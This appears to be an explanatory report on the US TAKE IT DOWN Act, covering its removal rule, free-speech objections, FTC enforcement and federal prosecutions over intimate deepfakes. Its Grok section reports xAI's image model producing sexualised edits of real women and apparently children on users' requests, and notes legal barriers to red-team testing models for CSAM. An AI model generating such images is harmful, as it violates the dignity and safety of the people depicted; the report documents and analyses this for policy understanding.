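Trump may have been joking. Miers reports that some people thought he was referring to a viral AI-generated video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet. The Act does not cover that video because it shows no intimate body part. Mithani reported that Bluesky removed fakes of Trump and Musk early in 2025, before the Act existed, and restored them once it was clear that they were newsworthy. Platforms can therefore remove political satire by mistake, and restore it, without legal pressure to do either. The Act's 48-hour deadline and the risk of FTC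 enforcement make mistaken removals more likely but do not encourage platforms to correct them.

### Bond's reply

Slade Bond answered these objections in his Perspective and, at greater length, in his memorandum of 8 April 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, published the memorandum.

Bond first argues that the First Amendment does not protect this speech. It does not protect CSAM, obscenity or speech integral to a crime, and he thinks nonconsensual images will always fall into one of these categories. That is doubtful, since a nude photograph of an adult is not obscene merely because someone shared it without her consent, and Congress cannot remove protection from speech just by making it a crime. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states had upheld laws against sharing such images. Most of those courts applied strict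 scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim.

Bond also argues that the Act would pass this test. Protecting people from sexual abuse is a compelling aim, and he says the Act is narrow because prosecutors must prove so much. This is a good argument for the criminal provision, and the state rulings support it, but it is a weak one for the removal rule because a person who asks a platform to remove an image doesn't have to prove anything.

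The memorandum makes a stronger case for the removal rule. Bond writes that each new publication harms the victim again and that criminal law alone has not stopped the images from spreading. He cites Anna McAdams, who told a Senate hearing that Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove fake nudes of her daughter despite repeated requests. Her case shows why a deadline is necessary, but not why the rule must lack an appeal or a penalty for false requests. A court looking for the least restrictive means would ask about both. Bond also thinks that victims' self-censorship outweighs what he sees as theoretical harm to pornography.

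On political misuse, Bond says that the FTC would get only the authority it already has to police unfair and deceptive business practices, which it could use to harass platforms today if it wanted to. But under the Act, a failure to comply automatically counts as a violation, so the FTC no longer has to show that leaving up a particular image was unfair or deceptive. The Act also lets the FTC pursue nonprofit organisations, which are normally outside its reach. Bond's point is also only about the FTC, not Kelley's fear that a politician could simply send requests to platforms.

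### Where the exclusions are

EFF argued that the removal rule might cover "any images involving intimate or sexual content". Bond replied that Section 4 gives "intimate visual depiction" one meaning throughout the Act, taken from the 2022 law that lets victims sue, and that this definition "expressly excludes" commercial pornography and matters of public concern.

He is right that the definition applies to the whole Act, so EFF's reading was too broad. But he is wrong about the exclusions. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* defines the term in subsection (a)(5), which mentions neither commercial pornography nor public concern. Both appear in subsection (b)(4), a list of cases in which a person "may not bring an action for relief under this section". That list limits lawsuits under the 2022 law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act adopts the definition but not the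 list.

A footnote in Bond's own memorandum cites subsection (b)(4) for the exclusions. The Department of Justice's guide for victims, *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, likewise describes commercial pornography as outside "this type of lawsuit." CDT's letter had correctly identified the problem, which is that the criminal provisions have such limits but the removal rule does not.

The lack of an exclusion for consensual pornography has milder consequences than the critics implied. A removal request is valid only if someone published the image without the person's consent, so the rule does not cover a film that a performer agreed to release. If another user reposts the film without her permission, she can probably have the copy removed, even though the 2022 law might not let her sue. The missing exclusion may therefore help performers.

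The rule's effect on news is the more serious problem. Goldman mentions Anthony Weiner, the former congressman who sent women explicit pictures of himself. Suppose a politician denies doing this and a recipient posts one of the pictures to prove it. She may well commit no crime, because the picture is a matter of public concern. But he did not consent to its publication, so he can file a request and the platform must remove the picture. A penalty for false requests would not prevent this, because his request is truthful. The Act excludes services that consist mainly of content the provider has chosen, so a newspaper's own website would usually be exempt, but a post of the same picture on social media would not. The definition does leave out people who voluntarily exposed themselves in a public place, such as demonstrators at a nude protest.

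### Private and encrypted messages

The Act defines a covered platform as a service for the public that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, including messages". The definition excludes email and internet access providers but does not mention private messaging. CDT wanted an explicit exclusion for encrypted services. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the exclusion was unnecessary because the bill applied only to "forums", which in her view did not include private channels.

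The rest of the definition counts against her reading, though it fits the ordinary meaning of "forum". The word "messages" follows immediately, and Congress would hardly have needed to exclude email if the definition already excluded private communication. The FTC (2026) also disagrees with her. Its May announcement listed messaging among the services the Act covers. A messaging company might do better to argue that sending an image to one person does not "publish" it.

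A company that runs an end-to-end encrypted service cannot read what its users send. Miers and EFF warn that companies might weaken or abandon encryption to find reported images. The Act's text does not require this. It requires reasonable efforts and covers only known copies, and a company can plausibly say that it does not know of, and cannot locate, a picture it cannot see. However, no court has interpreted this wording, and an explicit exclusion for encrypted services would not have harmed the victim in the example, because her picture was on a public forum.

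### The failed amendments and the argument for urgency

House Democrats proposed amendments to address two of the main objections. Debbie Dingell of Michigan proposed one to protect material relevant to the public interest, which might have covered the politician's picture. The committee rejected it along party lines. Frank Pallone of New Jersey proposed another against false reports, to protect images published with the subject's consent. He called it a "common sense guardrail", but it also failed. Democrats who had backed the amendments still supported the bill.

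Nina Jankowicz made a similar choice. When Williams asked her about the criticism, she replied by email that young women were facing an "epidemic" of this abuse and had no recourse, but she did not say that the critics were wrong. "They couldn't wait another moment, and neither could I," she wrote.

Her urgency is easier to defend for the removal rule than for the criminal provision. Williams cited the DEFIANCE Act and the SHIELD Act, which would criminalize sharing intimate images, as signs that Congress could help victims with less risk to speech. But neither bill would make platforms remove anything, so anyone who wanted a removal duty in 2025 could support only the TAKE IT DOWN Act. However, platforms had a year before the rule applied, so Congress could have passed the criminal provision at once and spent some of that year on an appeal procedure, though it might not have returned to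 the subject.

### Since May 2026

Nobody appears to have sued over the removal rule since it took effect, and nobody seems to have documented a false request under the Act taking down a lawful image. xAI's free speech suit concerns Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

The silence is only weak evidence that the critics were wrong. Platforms do not have to publish the requests they receive or tell users why a picture disappeared. The FTC (2026) invited complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to submit them, so those complaints will reveal little about wrongful removals. EFF has promised to watch for wrongful removals and to press platforms to disclose what they take down. Many known abuses of the DMCA came to light because journalists or businesses noticed that their own work was missing. A performer who loses one photograph has less reason to investigate and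 fewer people to tell.

It could take years for a court to rule on the removal rule. Goldman expected the large platforms to avoid a fight with Trump, in which case no court would rule until the FTC took action against a company with the money and motivation to resist. Such a company could invoke Section 230 as well as the First Amendment, since the Act does not say how the removal rule fits with Section 230. The FTC would probably answer that the newer law overrides the older one. If the company won on the First Amendment, the criminal provision that Franks helped to draft would survive, because the Act keeps its other parts in force if a court strikes one down.

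## Enforcement, platforms and the Grok case

If the forum leaves the woman's picture up past Wednesday morning, she can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act against the forum. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue a platform themselves, and Section 230 blocks most of the claims they might bring under other laws. The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue the coworker, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote on it by late November 2026, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article on the activist site YAC News.

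### From a complaint to a penalty

Victims can complain through a website that the FTC opened on 19 May 2026. The FTC does not have to act on a complaint, but its staff can investigate, and the agency can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Federal law counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a forum that left one picture up ten days too long could owe as much as $530,880. Any penalties would go to the Treasury, not to the victim.

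To win penalties, the FTC must show that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. Warning letters help because a company that has received one can hardly claim it didn't know.

The Justice Department separately prosecutes whoever published the image, so the coworker could go to prison even if the forum removed it on time. The forum could have to pay a penalty even if nobody identified him.

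### Doubts about the FTC

A month before the Act became law, Mithani asked whether the FTC could enforce it. The agency had already laid off staff, and officials from Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme had begun work there, which usually meant more cuts. President Trump had also removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Both sued, arguing that a Supreme Court precedent barred him from dismissing them without cause. Omny Miranda Martone, founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, told Mithani that the layoffs and partisanship would make it harder to hold companies to the removal rule.

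Representative Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have made the Act conditional on the two commissioners' return. The House Energy and Commerce Committee rejected it along party lines. The amendment was a poor way to help victims, since the Act would have done nothing for as long as Trump refused to reinstate the commissioners, but it made more sense as a protest about the agency's independence.

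Independence and staffing are separate problems. Removing two commissioners takes away two people who could have objected publicly if the FTC spared a company close to the president, though it doesn't reduce the number of investigators. Such favoritism was easy to imagine in April 2025, when Musk was leading the cuts and owned X, one of the platforms the FTC would have to police.

### What Branum asked of platforms

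Branum worried that a platform could satisfy the FTC and still fail victims. The Act gives companies a lot of room to design their reporting process, and a CDT report had found that existing processes were often confusing. Platforms buried their policies in long legal documents, and some accepted reports only from account holders. A woman in distress might have to join the site showing her picture before she could report it and, if the site checks ages, hand over sensitive personal information.

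In her August 2025 Perspective, Branum asked platforms to let people report images without an account and in several ways. A report button next to the image is useful, but she thought nobody should have to go back to the image to report it. She wanted plainly written policies that ban both real and AI-generated images, and links to helplines and legal aid as soon as someone files a report. She also wanted companies to publish more about how they handle requests, and to use what they learn to avoid removing lawful and consensual images.

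The Act requires little of what Branum proposes beyond a plain explanation of the removal process. Of the other proposals, reporting without an account is the most likely to be a legal duty already, because the person shown has the right to request removal whether or not she uses the site. The rest depend on the platform's goodwill. Branum's proposals could improve a large social network that wants to be seen as responsible, but they are unlikely to influence a site that exists to publish sexual deepfakes.

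For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five of the 16, including Bluesky and Twitch, it could not find a way to report without logging in, though two of the five said they would offer one from 19 May. Several forms did not mention deepfakes. Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, found that ads for paid services could push the forms down in search results.

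Branum's complaint about accounts therefore still applied to a minority of these platforms. But Indicator examined only the forms and did not submit requests to time the removals, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Having a form does not show that a platform removes images. X already had one in 2024, when it left up the nudes that researchers reported.

### The Grok episode

On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk encouraged X users to try editing pictures with Grok, which xAI had built into the site. People soon replied to women's photographs with instructions for Grok to undress them, and the results appeared publicly on X. *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* (Padilla, 2026) quotes prompts including "remove her school outfit".

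Hendrix published his interview with Pfefferkorn on 4 January 2026. In his questions, he cited Reuters journalists who had watched X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to use Grok to put people, often young women, in bikinis. Grok produced the image in about one in five attempts.

*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) cites a later, far higher figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks. More than 23,000 of them appeared to show children. At the rate Reuters saw, Grok would have made only about 40,000 bikini pictures in two weeks. Reuters may have observed an unusually quiet ten minutes, but the two groups probably also counted different things, since Reuters looked only at requests to edit photographs of people.

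Hendrix also asked about xAI's reaction. The company had answered Reuters with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk had posted laughing emojis. Pfefferkorn thought it unwise to make light of real victims. She expected most large platforms to comply with the Act in good faith and called xAI an outlier. She also said the problem was not new to the company, because people training Grok had told Business Insider months earlier about many requests for CSAM.

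### When the company's own model makes the image

Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that a company faces a clearer legal risk with images than with text. Turning a photograph of a real child into CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years, so Section 230 gives no protection. But she said prosecutors had not really enforced the law against companies that knowingly host CSAM, at least not publicly.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects xAI from civil lawsuits over fakes that Grok makes. The law covers only content that someone else provides, so a victim can argue that xAI helped create the fake and loses that protection. Musk wrote, in a post that Padilla quotes, that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Techdirt reported that xAI sued one such user in July 2026, while several people were suing xAI over Grok's images.

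The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offence is harder to apply to xAI, because it covers only someone who "knowingly" publishes an image. Grok posted pictures automatically, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew about a particular one before a victim complained. A prosecutor could more easily prove that executives knew about the general pattern, which the press had reported widely, but a court might not accept that as enough.

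Pfefferkorn also said that more careful companies have difficulty testing whether their models can make CSAM. A tester has to prompt the model for it, and if the model produces it, the tester has requested and now possesses illegal material. She and her Stanford colleagues found that employees and companies avoided such tests because employees feared prison and companies feared prosecution. She wants developers to have a legal way to run them, partly because a model can produce explicit images that nobody asked for.

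This is a good argument for changing the law on testing, but it excuses very little of what happened with Grok. Federal law does not prohibit making a fake nude of a consenting adult, so xAI could have tested the feature on photographs of willing adult staff. Blocking Grok from undressing anyone in a real photograph would have protected children too.

### Whether the bikini images were illegal

Senator Cruz called the Grok images "a clear violation of my legislation". In January 2026 the Act did not yet require platforms to remove anything, so he could only have meant its criminal offences. These apply only to an "intimate visual depiction", which does not include a fake that puts a clothed woman into an ordinary bikini. His statement was therefore too broad, and many of the pictures Reuters counted probably fall outside the Act.

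Pfefferkorn was more cautious when she told Padilla that many of the skimpier pictures could be illegal. Some users asked for a "very transparent mini-bikini" or for women dressed in dental floss. DiResta and Szóka (2026) describe requests for people wearing nothing but oil or "donut glaze". Such pictures could well show uncovered nipples or genitals, which the definition covers. The definition also covers "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that such a display can occur through clothing. That case concerned videos of young girls, so a court might not extend it to a fake of an adult.

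She advised requesting removal anyway, because the Act gives platforms a reason to take down doubtful images. She criticised the same incentive in May, when she told Indicator that it encouraged platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". The hasty removals that free speech groups fear would benefit a woman whose bikini fake falls just outside the definition.

### How X and the regulators responded

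X announced on 14 January, three weeks after Musk's post, that it would no longer let Grok edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Other governments had already begun to act. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. The European Commission followed on 26 January, and Ireland's data protection regulator in February, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026).

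Ofcom and the Commission both wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before it introduced the features. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require such an assessment and applies only after someone has published an image. Pfefferkorn's account of filtering shows why this approach works poorly for Grok. Platforms are good at recognising images they already know about, but an image generator can keep making new ones. After a platform removes one image, a user can prompt Grok for another, and the victim has to request removal again because the new image is not an identical copy. If it works, a restriction on the tool avoids this problem.

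In the United States, Hendrix and Jahangir had found no official response from any federal regulator by 16 January. That day California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images, and more than 30 state attorneys general also criticised Grok, as Quartz reported. The FTC could not yet enforce the removal rule, but it could still enforce its general consumer protection law. It had used that law in a 2018 case against a business that had disclosed people's intimate images without consent, which the FTC (2026) cited in a footnote to a warning letter it sent to other companies in May.

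Pfefferkorn had doubted that the federal government would act. She pointed to Musk's links with the Trump administration and to a staff shortage, as the government had moved many child exploitation investigators and prosecutors to immigration work. Platforms were also seeing less follow-up on the CSAM they reported.

### The FTC's record since May 2026

About a week before the deadline, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 20 May the FTC (2026) wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, warning that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. It gave them 48 hours to contact the agency about how they would comply.

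The second set of letters went out quickly and to the right businesses, but the legal complaint was an odd fit for those businesses. Nudify tools do most of their harm by making images, which users can save and send elsewhere. A company could add a request form, answer every request and still sell fake nudes. In July, San Francisco's city attorney tried a more direct approach and demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores, Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims*.

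In June Orrick described enforcement of the Act as "in full swing". For platforms, enforcement seems to have consisted of letters and guidance. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act by early December 2026, or published how many complaints it has received. In late September it was still explaining to victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

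This fits the fears that Mithani reported but does not confirm them, because FTC investigations often take more than a year and the rule had applied for less than seven months. The agency also still goes to court. In October the FTC (2026) announced a suit against Digital Forensics, which it accuses of misleading victims of sextortion, a form of blackmail that often involves intimate images. A court temporarily halted the firm's activities. The case concerns deceptive marketing, not the removal rule, but it suggests that the FTC can still litigate in this area.

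Pfefferkorn told Indicator she expected politically uneven enforcement, in which X might face few consequences while companies with fewer allies in government hurried to comply. Nobody can test this yet, because there are no cases to compare. X did receive one of the reminder letters, and Indicator found a reporting option on X that named the Act, which some other platforms did not offer.

In January Pfefferkorn asked platforms to include in their transparency reports how many removal requests they received, how many they complied with, and why they refused the rest. Branum had asked for something similar. These figures would show which platforms rarely remove anything, but to show how many removals were mistakes, platforms would have to let users appeal and publish how often they won. The FTC could also help by publishing the number of complaints about each platform.

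### The federal prosecutions

The Justice Department has done more than the FTC. James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). He had sent at least six women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nudes. Some of the fakes showed a woman having sex with her father. He harassed one of the women anonymously while texting her as a sympathetic friend.

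Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. The sentence is a poor guide to the Act's own penalties, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Under the Act, the maximum sentence for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years. Ohio had no specific law on deepfakes, but the Act let prosecutors charge him for the forgeries themselves.

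In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men. According to Beck, one allegedly posted fakes of famous women on a page that had at least 2.1 million visits. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, is accused of publishing about 113 albums of at least 50 women, including fakes made from high school graduation pictures.

The following month the government used the Act to seize two web domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, which visitors could browse by tags such as "rape". Italian police had alerted US authorities, and French police arrested a man in Nice. A seizure can take a whole collection offline without any removal requests. The operators could relaunch the sites under another name, so the arrest may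 matter as much as the seizure.

These cases partly answer Susanna Gibson's fear that federal prosecutors would have no time for this abuse. Each involves several victims or a very large audience, as one would expect from a department with limited staff. Beck doubts that the Act will work as well against isolated abuse by former boyfriends, classmates and colleagues. Prosecutors have not yet charged anyone like the admiring coworker, whose case involves one picture and one victim.
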